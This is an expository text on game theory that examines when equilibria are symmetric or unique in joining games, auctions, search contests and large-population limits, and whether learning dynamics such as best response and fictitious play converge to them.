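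The proof follows the same reasoning. In an equilibrium where a certain set of types joins, making information more similar leads types in the set to expect more of the others to join, and types outside it to expect fewer. Every type therefore has at least as much reason to keep its original choice, so the old equilibrium survives and new ones may appear.

When joining is less attractive the more others join, similarity in costs shrinks the set of pure symmetric equilibria instead. Suppose v(x) = 1 − x and the two possible costs are 0.4 and 0.6. If costs are independent, "join if your cost is low" is an equilibrium. If firms tend to have similar costs, a low-cost firm expects joining to be worth only 0.2 when others follow this strategy, which is less than its cost of 0.4. The strategy is then no longer an equilibrium, and no other pure symmetric equilibrium exists.

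With more than two types, greater correlation isn't enough. Basak and colleagues illustrate this with a bank run in which each of two depositors sees a bad, middling or good signal. Raising the correlation can make a depositor with a middling signal think the other's signal is more likely to be good and less likely to be bad. That depositor then has less reason to run, so the largest possible run may become smaller.

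### Can players use different rules?

In a large population with continuous costs, players with the same cost act alike in every equilibrium because they all face the same share x. With only a few players, each faces a different group of opponents, so asymmetric equilibria can exist, as they did for the two village crews.

Suppose two players have independent costs, uniform on [0, 1], and joining is worth v(x) = 1 − x to a player whose opponent joins with probability x. If the first player joins whenever their cost is at most 0.8, joining is worth 0.2 to the second, who joins at costs up to 0.2. Joining is then worth 0.8 to the first player, which matches their cutoff, so this is an equilibrium. Any two cutoffs that add up to 1 also form an equilibrium, so the game has infinitely many asymmetric equilibria as well as the symmetric one, where both cutoffs are 1/2. With cutoffs of 0.8 and 0.2,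 the players' average payoffs are 0.32 and 0.02, compared with 0.125 each in the symmetric equilibrium.

Earlier, repeated best response alternated between these same two cutoffs, 0.2 and 0.8. In a two-player game, an asymmetric equilibrium is a pair of different strategies that are best responses to each other, so it always corresponds to such a cycle. Here the highest density times the slope of v is exactly 1, so the contraction condition just fails. If costs were uniform on [0, 2], the product would be 1/2, and in the only equilibrium both players would join when their costs were at most 2/3.

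If v is increasing and costs are independent, the joining game has no asymmetric equilibria. Suppose Ann joined more often than Bob. They face the same opponents except for each other, so Bob expects at least as many others to join as Ann does. This gives Bob at least as much reason to join, which contradicts the assumption that he joins less often. The game can still have several symmetric equilibria because of positive feedback, and congestion can create asymmetric ones.

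### First-price and second-price auctions

The contraction method gives only a limited result for auctions because payoffs jump at ties. Mason and Valentinyi must assume that the slopes of the bidding rules stay within fixed bounds, so their theorem doesn't exclude equilibria with steeper or flatter rules.

Maskin and Riley (2003), in *Uniqueness of equilibrium in sealed high-bid auctions*, use differential equations to show that the symmetric equilibrium is the only one in a first-price auction with identical bidders and independent private values. They conclude that none of these bidders could benefit from a reputation for bidding aggressively.

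The main idea is easiest to see with two risk-neutral bidders. Let φ₁(b) and φ₂(b) be the values at which bidders 1 and 2 bid b. Bidder 1 maximizes (v − b)F(φ₂(b)), so in equilibrium

f(φ₂(b))φ₂′(b)/F(φ₂(b)) = 1/(φ₁(b) − b).

The same equation holds with the two bidders swapped. Both must have the same highest bid, since a bidder whose highest bid exceeded the rival's could lower it and still win for certain. At that bid, φ₁ and φ₂ both equal the highest possible value. Since they start from the same point and satisfy the same pair of equations, they must also be equal at every lower bid, so the equilibrium is symmetric. The earlier calculation then determines the bidding rule.

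The theorem assumes that values have an upper limit, that nobody bids more than their value, and that the lowest value has positive probability. A reserve price slightly above the lowest value ensures the last condition. Only bids that have a chance of winning are unique, since a bidder whose value is below the reserve price can submit any losing bid. Maskin and Riley conjecture that there are infinitely many asymmetric equilibria if values have no upper limit.

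Bichler and colleagues also credit the uniqueness result to Lebrun's 2006 paper *Uniqueness of the equilibrium in first-price auctions*. In *Uniqueness in symmetric first-price auctions with affiliation*, McAdams (2007) shows that the auction with symmetric, risk-averse bidders still has only one monotone pure equilibrium even when types are affiliated and bidders' values can depend on one another's information.

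In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Bidding one's value is weakly dominant, meaning no other bid does better, whatever the rivals bid. It is therefore a symmetric equilibrium for everyone to bid their value. There are also asymmetric equilibria. Suppose all values lie in [0, 1], one bidder always bids 1, and the others always bid 0. The first bidder wins and pays nothing. Anyone else would have to pay at least 1 to win, so nobody gains by deviating.

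With two bidders, there is a range of equilibria between these extremes, one for each k between 0 and 1. Each bidder bids their value if it is above k. If bidder 1's value is below k, they bid k, and if bidder 2's value is below k, they bid 0. Bidder 2 would then have to pay at least k to win, which is more than their value. When bidder 1's value is below k, they win for free if bidder 2's value is also below k, and otherwise lose only to a bid above their own value.

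These equilibria rely on bids that are hard to justify if a bidder has any doubt about what the rival will do. A bidder with value 0.3 who bids 1 does no better than by bidding 0.3, and loses 0.3 if the rival unexpectedly bids 0.6. In a first-price auction, the winner pays their own bid, so bidding more than is needed to win costs them money. Maskin and Riley mention that a war of attrition and an ascending auction for an object worth the same to everyone also have infinitely many asymmetric equilibria.

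### A contest between searchers

In *Search Contests*, Ozdenoren and Erkurt (2026) study a game in which the number of players determines whether asymmetric equilibria exist. Each of N players draws values at random, at a cost of c per draw, until they accept one. Players can't see each other's draws. The player who accepts the highest value wins a prize W. For example, several firms might each develop prototypes until they have one good enough to submit.

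In the only symmetric equilibrium, each player accepts a draw with probability

p = Nc/W.

A draw exactly at the threshold never wins, since everyone else submits something higher. A player holding such a draw is indifferent between submitting it and searching again, so searching again must also be worth zero. The next draw costs c and meets the threshold with probability p. If it does, it wins the prize W with probability 1/N, where N is the number of players. Hence c = pW/N. With three players, a prize of 1 and a cost of 0.1, each player accepts the top 30 per cent of draws.

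With two players, there is no asymmetric equilibrium. Suppose player 1 accepted draws with probability p₁ and player 2 with a lower probability p₂. A draw at player 1's threshold would never win, so the same reasoning gives p₂ = 2c/W. But player 2 would sometimes win with a draw at their own threshold, so they are indifferent there only if Wp₂²/(2p₁) = c. Together, these equations imply p₁ = p₂, which contradicts the assumption that p₂ is lower.

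With three or more players, asymmetric equilibria exist. In the example with three players, one player can accept the top 26.7 per cent of draws while the other two accept the top 35.6 per cent. The more selective player earns 1/16 on average, and the others earn nothing.

Ozdenoren and Erkurt discount these equilibria because they aren't robust. The less selective players sometimes accept draws below the selective player's threshold, although such draws can't win. They are indifferent because searching further is also worth zero. But if the selective player occasionally submitted a low value by mistake, the others would want to raise their thresholds, and the equilibrium would no longer hold.

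A deadline removes this indifference. If players can make only a fixed number of draws, at least two, and can return to earlier ones, each player sometimes runs out of draws and has to submit a low value, so low submissions can win. Ozdenoren and Erkurt prove that if Nc < W, this version has exactly one equilibrium for any number of players, and that it is symmetric.

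## Does a large population give the same answer as a finite game?

Economists often replace a large group of players with an infinite population because this makes the equilibrium easier to find. In the joining game, for example, the equilibrium condition becomes x = F(v(x)), with no binomial probabilities. The replacement assumes that no player can change the population state alone, and that chance averages out, so the players' strategy determines what share of them will take each action.

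Both assumptions are nearly true for large groups. In a group of n players, one player can change the share who join by only 1/n. If each player joins independently with probability 1/2, the standard deviation of that share is 0.16 with ten players and 0.005 with 10,000.

Having infinitely many players doesn't by itself make each of them negligible. Kim and Yannelis (1997), in *Existence of Equilibrium in Bayesian Games with Infinitely Many Players*, distinguish two kinds of model. In the first, the players are a set of individuals, and any of them can affect the others' payoffs, as when everyone wants to copy player 1. In the second, each group of players has a size, a single player has size zero, and only groups of positive size affect other players' payoffs. The population state makes sense only in the second kind of model.

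### Why is it hard to toss infinitely many coins?

Suppose there is one player for each number between 0 and 1, and each tosses a coin to decide whether to join. Half the players in every interval should join. But a set with a well-defined length cannot contain exactly half of every interval, because it must fill either nearly all of some very short intervals or almost none of any interval. The set of joiners therefore has no well-defined length, so the share of players who join is undefined.

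Joseph Doob identified this problem in 1937. Sun and Zhang (2008), in *Individual Risk and Lebesgue Extension without Aggregate Uncertainty*, explain that the usual construction of independent draws is consistent with the absurd claim that the outcomes almost surely match any pattern chosen in advance, except for a negligible set of players. For example, one could claim that it is certain that nearly all the coins will land heads, although each coin is fair.

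Sun (2006), in *The exact law of large numbers via Fubini extension*, solves the problem by assigning sizes to more sets. The enlarged collection must have the Fubini property, meaning that averaging over players and then over chance gives the same result as averaging in the opposite order. An exact law of large numbers then holds. If almost all pairs of players have independent draws, the outcomes in any given group of positive size almost surely have the distribution given by averaging the members' individual probabilities. For example, if each player joins on the flip of a fair coin, exactly half of the group almost surely joins.

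The players can still be the numbers between 0 and 1. Sun and Zhang keep the length of every set that has one and assign sizes to some sets that had none. They divide the interval into infinitely many groups, each so scattered that it has no ordinary length, and give all members of a group the same draw. Each group has size zero under the new sizes, so almost all pairs of players still have independent draws.

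A modeller can avoid the problem by specifying the share of each type directly instead of deriving it from individual draws. Mas-Colell's equilibrium distributions do this, as does *Interim correlated rationalizability in large games* (2025), which describes a population only by the distribution of its members' characteristics. But if the shares are uncertain, the modeller still has to explain how a player's own type affects their beliefs about the shares.

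### When the proportions are uncertain

Hellwig derives these beliefs by assuming that types are exchangeable, meaning that swapping players' names doesn't change the joint distribution of their types. In an infinite population, de Finetti's theorem then implies that types are independent once one knows their proportions. Uncertainty therefore has two parts. The common part consists of the proportions and anything else that affects everyone, such as the quality of a bank's assets. The individual part is each player's type, and it averages out across the population.

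For example, the two firms that buy the same fuel each had low costs with probability 0.5, and their costs matched with probability 0.8. They could come from a large population in which either 88.7 or 11.3 per cent of firms have low costs, with equal probability. Two firms from this population both have low costs with probability (0.887² + 0.113²)/2 = 0.4, as required.

Some exchangeable priors for two players can't be extended to a larger population. If costs can only be high or low, two firms could always have opposite costs, but among three firms at least two must have the same cost. In an infinite population, exchangeable types can't be negatively correlated.

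A bank run shows how uncertain proportions affect an equilibrium. Suppose a bank's assets are equally likely to be good or bad, and each depositor hears either good or bad news about them. 80 per cent of depositors hear bad news if the assets are bad, and 20 per cent do if they are good. A depositor who withdraws gets 1. One who waits gets 1.5 if at most half of the depositors withdraw, and otherwise gets nothing because the bank fails.

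"Withdraw if you hear bad news" is a symmetric equilibrium:

| News | Probability that the bank fails | Payoff from waiting | Payoff from withdrawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Good | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1 |

The news has no direct effect on a depositor's payoff. It matters because it is evidence about what others have heard and will therefore do. (It is also an equilibrium for everyone to wait or for everyone to withdraw, whatever the news.)

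The population state is random in this equilibrium, since either 20 or 80 per cent of depositors withdraw. Replacing it with its average would give the wrong answer, because if exactly half withdrew, the bank would survive and waiting would be worth 1.5 to everyone.

Adding more depositors doesn't remove this uncertainty. With n depositors, the share who hear bad news has variance 0.09 + 0.16/n. The 0.16/n term comes from individual luck and vanishes as n grows, but the 0.09 remains because it comes from the quality of the assets.

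If payoffs are also anonymous, Hellwig shows that players need beliefs only about the common part and about how many others use each strategy. Suppose a quarter of depositors never withdraw and the rest withdraw if they hear bad news. The share who withdraw is then 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6 if the assets are bad and 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.15 if they are good, regardless of which depositors never withdraw. Hellwig doesn't prove that an equilibrium exists in this general setting, but conjectures that Milgrom and Weber's methods would show it.

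In the example, asset quality affects payoffs only through withdrawals. In a currency attack like the one Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin modelled in 1998, speculators observe noisy signals of a country's economic fundamentals. Whether the attack succeeds depends on both the fundamentals and the number of attackers, so a speculator needs a joint belief about them. A bad signal encourages an attack both because the currency is probably weak and because others have probably seen bad signals too.

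Exchangeability can fail if some players have more in common with each other than with the rest. If a rumour spreads through one town, a depositor there will expect their neighbours, but not depositors elsewhere, to have heard it. Hellwig handles these cases by including observable characteristics, such as location, in a player's type. The common uncertainty then includes how many people in each town have heard the rumour.

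A common prior can include any probability distribution over the proportions of types, but it restricts how beliefs vary from type to type. In the bank run, depositors with bad news give odds of 4 to 1 that the assets are bad, which is 16 times the odds of 1 to 4 given by depositors with good news. The proportions of types imply the same ratio, since (0.8/0.2)/(0.2/0.8) = 16. If depositors with bad news instead thought the assets were bad with probability 0.9, the ratio would be 36, and no common prior could generate the two beliefs. Hellwig proves that passing a general version of this test is necessary and sufficient for a common prior when all types agree about what is possible.

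### Two players, three players and infinitely many

When types are independent, finite and infinite versions of a game can differ only because of chance variation among individuals and the effect of a player's own action. In the joining game, x is the share of the other players who join, so a player's own action doesn't affect it and only chance variation matters. If v(x) = 3x² − 2x³ and costs are uniform on [0, 1], the equilibrium shares in a large population are 0, 1/2 and 1.

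Now suppose each player has m opponents who join if their cost is at most t. The number of opponents who join, K, has a binomial distribution, and joining is worth

E[v(K/m)] = 3E[K²]/m² − 2E[K³]/m³

on average. To find these moments, count pairs and triples of opponents. There are m(m − 1) ordered pairs, and both members join with probability t², so E[K(K − 1)] = m(m − 1)t². Likewise, E[K(K − 1)(K − 2)] = m(m − 1)(m − 2)t³. Since K² = K(K − 1) + K and K³ = K(K − 1)(K − 2) + 3K(K − 1) + K,

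E[K²] = m(m − 1)t² + mt,

E[K³] = m(m − 1)(m − 2)t³ + 3m(m − 1)t² + mt.

Let p = (1 − 1/m)(1 − 2/m). Substituting the moments and collecting terms gives

E[v(K/m)] = p v(t) + (1 − p)t.

The expected value of joining is therefore a weighted average of v(t), its value in a large population, and t itself. A cutoff is an equilibrium if a player whose cost equals the cutoff is indifferent, which requires this expected value to equal t. The difference between them is

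E[v(K/m)] − t = −t(1 − t)(1 − 2t)(1 − 1/m)(1 − 2/m).

With one or two opponents, this is zero for every t, so every cutoff is an equilibrium. With three or more, it is zero only when t is 0, 1/2 or 1, so the finite game has the same cutoffs as the large population.

The small games are different because v(x) = x when x is 0, 1/2 or 1, and no other shares are possible with one or two opponents. The players never reach the parts of the curve where v(x) differs from x. The following table shows how the value of joining changes with the number of opponents when all of them use the cutoff 1/4:

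| Opponents | p | Expected value of joining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 0 | 0.250 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.229 |
| 10 | 0.72 | 0.183 |
| 100 | 0.97 | 0.159 |
| Infinitely many | 1 | 0.156 |

With three opponents, a player with cost 1/4 would lose only about 0.02 by following this rule. No player in that game can gain more than 0.022 by breaking any cutoff rule. An approximate equilibrium of a small game can therefore be far from every equilibrium of the large one.

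The cutoffs agree exactly for three or more opponents only because of the symmetric shape of v. If v(x) = 1 − x² instead, random variation in the share of joiners lowers the expected value of joining by t(1 − t)/m. The equilibrium cutoff is then 0.5 with one opponent, 0.591 with four and 0.617 with 100, compared with 0.618 in a large population.

### Do finite equilibria approach those of the large game?

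If v is continuous, the largest gap between E[v(K/m)] and v(t) over all t shrinks to zero as m grows. So if costs are uniform and the equilibrium cutoffs of the finite games approach some t as m grows, then t = v(t), which is the condition for an equilibrium in a large population.

A large population can give a different answer from a finite game when payoffs are not continuous. In an earlier example, the value of joining dropped suddenly once more than half of the others joined. Each finite version of that game has an equilibrium, and the cutoffs approach 1/2 as the number of players grows, but the large-population version has no equilibrium.

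Chen, Wu and Xu prove a general limit theorem in *Obvious approximate symmetric equilibrium in games with many players*. It covers finite games whose distribution of payoff functions approaches that of a large game. The set of actions must be compact, and payoffs must be continuous in a player's own action and in the shares of players taking each action.

Suppose each finite game has an ε-equilibrium, in which all but a fraction ε of players come within ε of their best payoff. Suppose also that ε shrinks to zero and the average action shares converge. Chen and colleagues show that the limiting shares come from a symmetric equilibrium of the large game, even if the finite equilibria aren't symmetric. In a symmetric equilibrium, players with the same payoff function use the same strategy, possibly a mixed one.

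The main step in the proof is to show that the actual shares are close to their averages. By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability that a single action's share differs from its average by more than d is at most 1/(4nd²). With 10,000 players, the probability of a difference above 0.05 is at most 0.01. Because payoffs are continuous in the shares, such small differences have little effect on them.

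Most earlier results of this kind covered only pure equilibria, which a finite game may not have. Chen and colleagues give the example of rock-paper-scissors with n players, where each player's payoff is the share of players they beat minus the share they lose to. This game has no pure equilibrium for any n ≥ 2, but it always has an equilibrium in which everyone chooses each action with probability one third.

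### Using the large game's strategy in a finite game

The "obvious" strategy in Chen and colleagues' title is for each player in a finite game to do what the large game's symmetric equilibrium prescribes for their payoff function. In one example, drivers choose between two roads. If a share x of drivers take the narrow road and a share y take the wide road, travel time is 2x on the narrow road and y on the wide one. In a large population, one third of drivers take the narrow road, and travel time is 2/3 on both roads.

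Now suppose each of ten drivers independently takes the narrow road with probability 1/3. A driver adds to the congestion on whichever road they choose, so the average travel time is 0.8 on the narrow road and 0.7 on the wide one. Always taking the wide road would save a driver 1/30 on average compared with randomizing. With n drivers the saving is 1/(3n), so the large game's strategy becomes almost optimal as n grows. In the exact symmetric equilibrium, each driver takes the narrow road with probability (n − 2)/(3(n − 1)), which is 0.296 for ten drivers.

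Chen and colleagues prove that the obvious strategies are ε-equilibria, with ε shrinking to zero, if the rule that assigns strategies to payoff functions is continuous almost everywhere. The continuity condition always holds if there are finitely many payoff functions. It also holds for a cutoff rule in the joining game with uniform costs, since the rule jumps only at the cutoff. For congestion games whose travel times change at a bounded rate, they show that ε shrinks at least almost as fast as 1/√n.

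Without this condition, an equilibrium of the large game can fail in finite games. Suppose each player has a number i between 0 and 1, chooses an action a, either 0 or 1, and gets i + (a − x)², where x is the share choosing 1. If x = 1/2, everyone is indifferent. The large game therefore has an equilibrium in which players with rational numbers choose 1 and every other player i chooses 1 with probability 1 − i. But in a finite game with players numbered 1/n, 2/n, …, 1, all the numbers are rational, so everyone chooses 1 under the same strategy. Each player could then gain (1 − 1/n)² by switching to 0.

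A finite game may have no exact equilibrium near the large game's equilibrium, even when the large game's strategies are nearly optimal in it. In another of Chen and colleagues' examples, action A gives a payoff of (x − θ)², where x is the share of players choosing A and θ is an irrational number between 0 and 1, while action B gives 0. The large game has an equilibrium in which a share θ chooses A. In a finite game, x is rational and can't equal θ, so A always gives a higher payoff than B, and the only equilibrium is for everyone to choose A. If players instead choose A with probability θ, each can gain only a small amount by switching to A for certain, and this gain shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

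According to *Graphon games and an idealized limit of large network games* (2025), Guilherme Carmona and Konrad Podczeck showed that exact equilibria of large finite games can approximate those of the large game. This doesn't contradict the example because, as Chen and colleagues note, Carmona and Podczeck's theorem doesn't fix the sequence of finite games in advance.

*The equilibrium properties of direct strategy profiles in games with many players* (Chen, Wu and Xu, 2024) examines whether players would regret their choices after seeing what everyone did. Under the same continuity condition, the probability that the realized actions form an approximate pure equilibrium approaches 1 as the number of players grows. With 10,000 drivers who each take the narrow road with probability 1/3, the two travel times differ by less than 0.03 about 97 per cent of the time.

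This result requires players to randomize independently in a game whose payoffs are fixed. It doesn't extend to uncertainty that all players share, as in the bank run. If the assets turn out to be good, the 20 per cent of depositors who withdrew would have done better to wait, however many depositors there are.

### Finite games with random types

Lacker and Ramanan (2017), in *Rare Nash Equilibria and the Price of Anarchy in Large Static Games*, study games in which types are drawn independently at random but every player sees everyone's type. If payoffs are continuous, the joint distribution of types and actions in any sequence of pure equilibria almost surely approaches the set of equilibria of the large game. When the large game has a unique equilibrium, the probability that this distribution is far from it falls exponentially with the number of players.

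For example, let v(x) = 1 − x, and suppose 100 players have uniformly distributed costs that everyone can see. At least 60 of them can join in equilibrium only if at least 60 have costs below about 0.4, which happens with probability less than 0.001.

*Correlated Equilibria in Large Anonymous Bayesian Games* (2021) proves a limit theorem for games with an uncertain common state. It uses Bayes correlated equilibria, which cover every outcome that could arise in a Bayesian equilibrium if the players had some additional information about the state. As the number of players grows and each player's weight shrinks to zero, any limit of these equilibria is the corresponding kind of equilibrium in the large game.

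These theorems don't cover first-price auctions. Lacker and Ramanan point out that a bidder's payoff jumps when their bid becomes the highest, and leave open whether their results still hold. It is also hard to treat a bidder as negligible, because a single bid can decide who wins and what the winner pays, however many bidders there are.

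## Do players who keep adjusting reach a symmetric equilibrium?

Players have no reason to abandon an equilibrium rule, but those who start with some other rule may never reach it. In the joining game with v(x) = 1 − x, repeated best response alternates forever between the cutoffs 0.2 and 0.8 because everyone changes their behaviour at the same time. If only a few players reconsider at a time, the share who join moves smoothly towards 1/2 and stays there. In some auctions, however, even gradual adjustment leads to an endless cycle.

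### Adjusting a few players at a time

Ely and Sandholm study a large population in which players occasionally get a chance to switch actions, and then take a best response to the current population state. Everyone gets these chances at the same average rate, which we can set to one per unit of time. The strategy σ then changes at the rate

dσ/dt = B(E(σ)) − σ.

For example, if 30 per cent of the players with a certain cost are joining and joining is their best response, that share rises at a rate of 0.7. The strategy stops changing only when σ = B(E(σ)), so the rest points are exactly the equilibria.

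When all players are identical, this kind of adjustment may not have a definite outcome. Suppose everyone has a cost of 1/2, v(x) = x, and half the population joins. Everyone is indifferent, so the players who reconsider may split evenly and keep x at 1/2 forever. But at any moment they might all start joining, and x would rise towards 1, or all start staying out, and x would fall towards 0. In 1995 Josef Hofbauer found a game in which a population of identical players can leave an equilibrium and return to it repeatedly.

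When costs are spread evenly over [0.4, 0.6], the share x who join changes at the rate F(x) − x = 4(x − 1/2) while x is in that range. A population that starts at exactly 1/2 must stay there, and a population that starts anywhere else can also follow only one path.

Ely and Sandholm prove that paths are unique if a small change in the population state changes the best responses of a correspondingly small share of players. In the joining game, this condition holds if v has a bounded slope and costs have a bounded density. A continuous cost distribution is not enough by itself. For example, if F(c) = √c and v(x) = x, the density of costs is infinite at zero. If nobody joins at first, the share of players who join can then stay at 0 forever or follow the path x = (1 − e^(−t/2))².

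This argument depends on how one measures the distance between strategies. If v(x) = x and x rises from 0.50 to 0.51, only players with costs between these numbers change their best response. If distance meant the largest change by any type, the old and new best responses would be as far apart as two strategies can be, however small the rise in x. The rate of change would then jump, and the usual proof that paths exist and are unique would fail. Ely and Sandholm therefore average the change over all types. If costs are uniform on [0, 1], only 1 per cent of players change their action in this example, so the two best responses are close.

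### Reading stability from the share who join

Best responses depend on the current strategy only through the population state. One can therefore find the path of the state without keeping track of who does what:

dx/dt = E(B(x)) − x.

In the joining game this becomes dx/dt = F(v(x)) − x. If costs are uniform on [0, 1] and v(x) = 1 − x, then dx/dt = 1 − 2x, so the distance between x and 1/2 shrinks in proportion to e^(−2t).

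The strategy can keep changing after the state has settled. Suppose this population starts with the reversed rule "join if your cost is at least 1/2". The share who join is already 1/2, and it stays there because low-cost players start joining as fast as high-cost players stop. After one unit of time, 37 per cent of the high-cost players are still joining, and this percentage falls towards zero.

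Ely and Sandholm prove that an equilibrium strategy is stable exactly when its action shares are stable under the simpler equation, even though many strategies produce the same shares. If the shares stay close to their equilibrium values, nearly every type's best response is its equilibrium action, so the strategy keeps moving towards a point near the equilibrium. Conversely, for any shares near the equilibrium ones, there is a strategy equally close to the equilibrium strategy that produces them, so if the strategy is stable, the shares are too. The result also holds for global stability, where every starting point leads to the equilibrium.

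For the joining game with v(x) = 3x² − 2x³ and uniform costs on [0, 1], the equation is

dx/dt = 3x² − 2x³ − x = −x(1 − x)(1 − 2x).

The rate is negative when x is between 0 and 1/2, and positive when x is between 1/2 and 1. The equilibria at 0 and 1 are therefore stable, and the one at 1/2 is unstable. If 40 per cent of the population joins at the start, the share falls to 10 per cent after 3.75 units of time. If 60 per cent joins, it rises to 90 per cent in the same time.

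A temporary subsidy can therefore have a permanent effect. We saw that a subsidy of 0.1 leaves "everyone joins" as the only equilibrium. The government can stop paying it once more than half the population has joined, since the share who join will then rise to 1 without it.

With two actions, the state is a single number, so it can't cycle. Cycles are possible with three or more actions. Ely and Sandholm mention versions of rock-paper-scissors with slightly varied payoffs in which the shares of players choosing each action cycle forever.

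### Stability of purified equilibria

The same equation shows whether a purified equilibrium is stable, which matters if we want to use private costs to justify a mixed equilibrium. *Evolution in Bayesian games II* (Sandholm, 2007) gives simple sufficient conditions for stability and for instability in two-player games. In a joining game with a large population, an equilibrium is stable if the density of costs at the cutoff times the slope of v is less than 1, and unstable if this product is greater than 1.

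In the earlier game where v(x) = x and all costs are close to 1/2, if costs are uniform on [0.4, 0.6], their density is 5, so the equilibrium in which half the population joins is unstable. If instead half the costs are uniform on [0.4, 0.45] and half on [0.55, 0.6], then F(x) = 1/2 for every x between 0.45 and 0.55. A small change in the share who join then leaves every player's best choice the same, so the disturbance dies out. Both distributions purify the same mixed equilibrium, but the resulting equilibrium is stable only under the second.

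If joining becomes less attractive as more people join, the slope of v is negative and the condition always holds. Purification is therefore more convincing for crowded fishing grounds than for messaging services, which become more attractive as more people join.

### When players with more to gain switch sooner

Ely and Sandholm assume that a player who would gain a little is as likely to switch as one who would gain a lot. In most other models of adjustment, players with more to gain switch faster. Zusai (2017), in *Nonaggregable evolutionary dynamics under payoff heterogeneity*, proves that in such models, knowing the current share of players choosing each action is generally not enough to predict how those shares will change.

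For example, let v(x) = 1 − x, with uniform costs on [0, 1], and suppose players switch at a rate equal to their gain. If everyone first decides by tossing a coin, half the population joins, and equal numbers then enter and leave. If instead the half who join are the players with costs between 0.25 and 0.75, those with costs below 0.25 gain 0.375 on average by joining, while those with costs between 0.5 and 0.75 gain only 0.125 on average by leaving. Each of these groups is a quarter of the population, so the share who join rises from its equilibrium value at an initial rate of 0.0625.

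Stability is easier to predict if the game has a potential, which is a function that rises whenever a player switches to a better action. In the joining game, a potential is

∫₀ˣ v(s) ds − (total cost of those who join).

When a few players with cost c join, the potential rises by v(x) − c for each of them, which is exactly their gain. For v(x) = 3x² − 2x³, if the players with the lowest costs join, the potential equals −x²(1 − x)²/2. It is highest at x = 0 and x = 1, the two stable equilibria, and lowest at x = 1/2. (The potential doesn't measure welfare. It is zero at both stable equilibria, although the average payoff is 0 at one and 1/2 at the other.)

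Zusai proves that in games with a potential, the same equilibria are locally stable under a wide class of dynamics, including Ely and Sandholm's. The result requires that players stop switching only when they are all taking best responses, and that actions with higher payoffs tend to gain users. The starting points that lead to each equilibrium may differ between dynamics. In a game where players want to match each other, the shares of players taking each action can start near those of a stable equilibrium and move away from them if the wrong types are taking each action and switching rates vary enough.

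Zusai applies this result to road tolls and similar charges. In the joining game with v(x) = 1 − x, each joiner lowers the others' total payoff by x. Suppose the government charges joiners a fee of x and updates it as the share changes. Players then join if their cost is at most 1 − 2x, and the share settles at 1/3, which gave the highest average payoff earlier. The government only has to observe x, not who is joining or how quickly different types respond.

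*Evolutionary dynamics in heterogeneous populations* extends the theory to payoffs that depend on which types take each action, and to populations where different types follow different rules for switching actions. Paths are unique if switching rates are bounded and vary continuously with payoffs. If players always jump to an exact best response, uniqueness again requires that small changes in behaviour affect the best responses of only a few types. Mukherjee and Roy instead smooth the best responses, and prove convergence in potential games and in a class of games where actions tend to become less attractive as more players choose them.

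### An auction in which bidders never settle down

Fictitious play, a 1951 learning model, is closely related to the best-response dynamic. In each round, every player chooses a best response to the average of all past play. That average moves in the same direction as behaviour under the best-response dynamic, but more and more slowly, because each new round changes the average less. Round k of fictitious play corresponds roughly to time ln k in the best-response dynamic.

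Heymann (2026), in *On the Role of Tie-Breaking Rules in the Convergence of Fictitious Play*, gives a small first-price auction in which this process fails to find the equilibrium. There are two bidders, who each have value 1 with probability 1/3 and value 0 with probability 2/3, independently of each other. They can bid 0, 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3, and a fair coin toss settles ties. Both always use the same strategy. A bidder with value 0 bids 0. In the only symmetric equilibrium, a bidder with value 1 mixes as follows:

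| Bid | Probability | Chance of winning | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4/13 | 28/39 | 42/65 |
| 0.2 | 3/13 | 21/26 | 42/65 |
| 0.3 | 6/13 | 12/13 | 42/65 |

Bidding 0 would give only 1/3, compared with 42/65 ≈ 0.65 for the other bids.

Under fictitious play, the best bid for a high-value bidder keeps cycling. If high-value rivals have mostly bid 0.1, the best bid is 0.2, which beats them. If they have mostly bid 0.2, the best bid is 0.3. But if they have mostly bid 0.3, the best bid goes back to 0.1, which still beats every rival with value 0.

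To find out whether this rotation dies down, let A be 60 times the payoff advantage of bidding 0.1 over 0.2, and let B be 60 times the advantage of 0.2 over 0.3. Both are zero at the equilibrium. While high-value bidders keep making the same bid, the point (A, B) moves in a straight line towards a fixed target, which is (−3, 6) if they bid 0.1, (−4, −2) for 0.2, and (4, −3) for 0.3.

Start when the best bid is just switching from 0.1 to 0.2, so that A = 0 and B = s for some s > 0. One rotation then has three stages:

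1. High-value bidders bid 0.2 until 0.3 is equally good. At that point B = 0 and A = −r, where r = 4s/(s + 2).
2. They bid 0.3 until 0.1 is equally good. At that point A = q and B = −q, where q = 3r/(r + 1).
3. They bid 0.1 until 0.2 is equally good again. At that point A = 0 and B = 3q/(q + 3).

Substituting for q and r gives the value of B after a full rotation, as a function of its value at the start:

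P(s) = 12s/(9s + 2).

For small s, P(s) is close to 6s, so each rotation takes the bidders about six times as far from the equilibrium. Starting from s = 0.01, successive rotations give 0.06, 0.27, 0.74, 1.02 and 1.10. These values approach 10/9, the only positive solution of P(s) = s. Bidders who start at s = 10/9 return to it after each rotation, so they follow a closed loop. The loop is stable because P(s) is greater than s below 10/9 and less than s above it. The slope of P at 10/9 is 1/6, so each rotation near the loop removes about five sixths of the remaining distance to it.

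Solving for the bids at s = 10/9 gives the average past behaviour of high-value bidders at each switch:

| Best bid switches | Share of 0.1 | Share of 0.2 | Share of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.44 |
| From 0.2 to 0.3 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| From 0.3 to 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.71 |
| Equilibrium | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.46 |

A rotation takes ln 6 units of time, so the number of rounds played grows sixfold during each one. A rotation that starts in round 1,000 ends around round 6,000, and the bidders make the same bid for longer and longer stretches.

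The cycle is far from the equilibrium in bids but not in payoffs. If both bidders drew their bids from the average strategy at any point on the cycle, a high-value bidder would gain less than 0.01 by switching to the best bid. Someone who only needs an approximate equilibrium could therefore use these averages.

### Changing what happens in a tie

Heymann restores convergence by giving both bidders a payoff of zero whenever they tie. This rule would be strange in a real auction, but it is useful for computing an equilibrium. Under it, a bid wins only against lower bids, so its payoff doesn't depend on how often the rival makes the same bid or a higher one.

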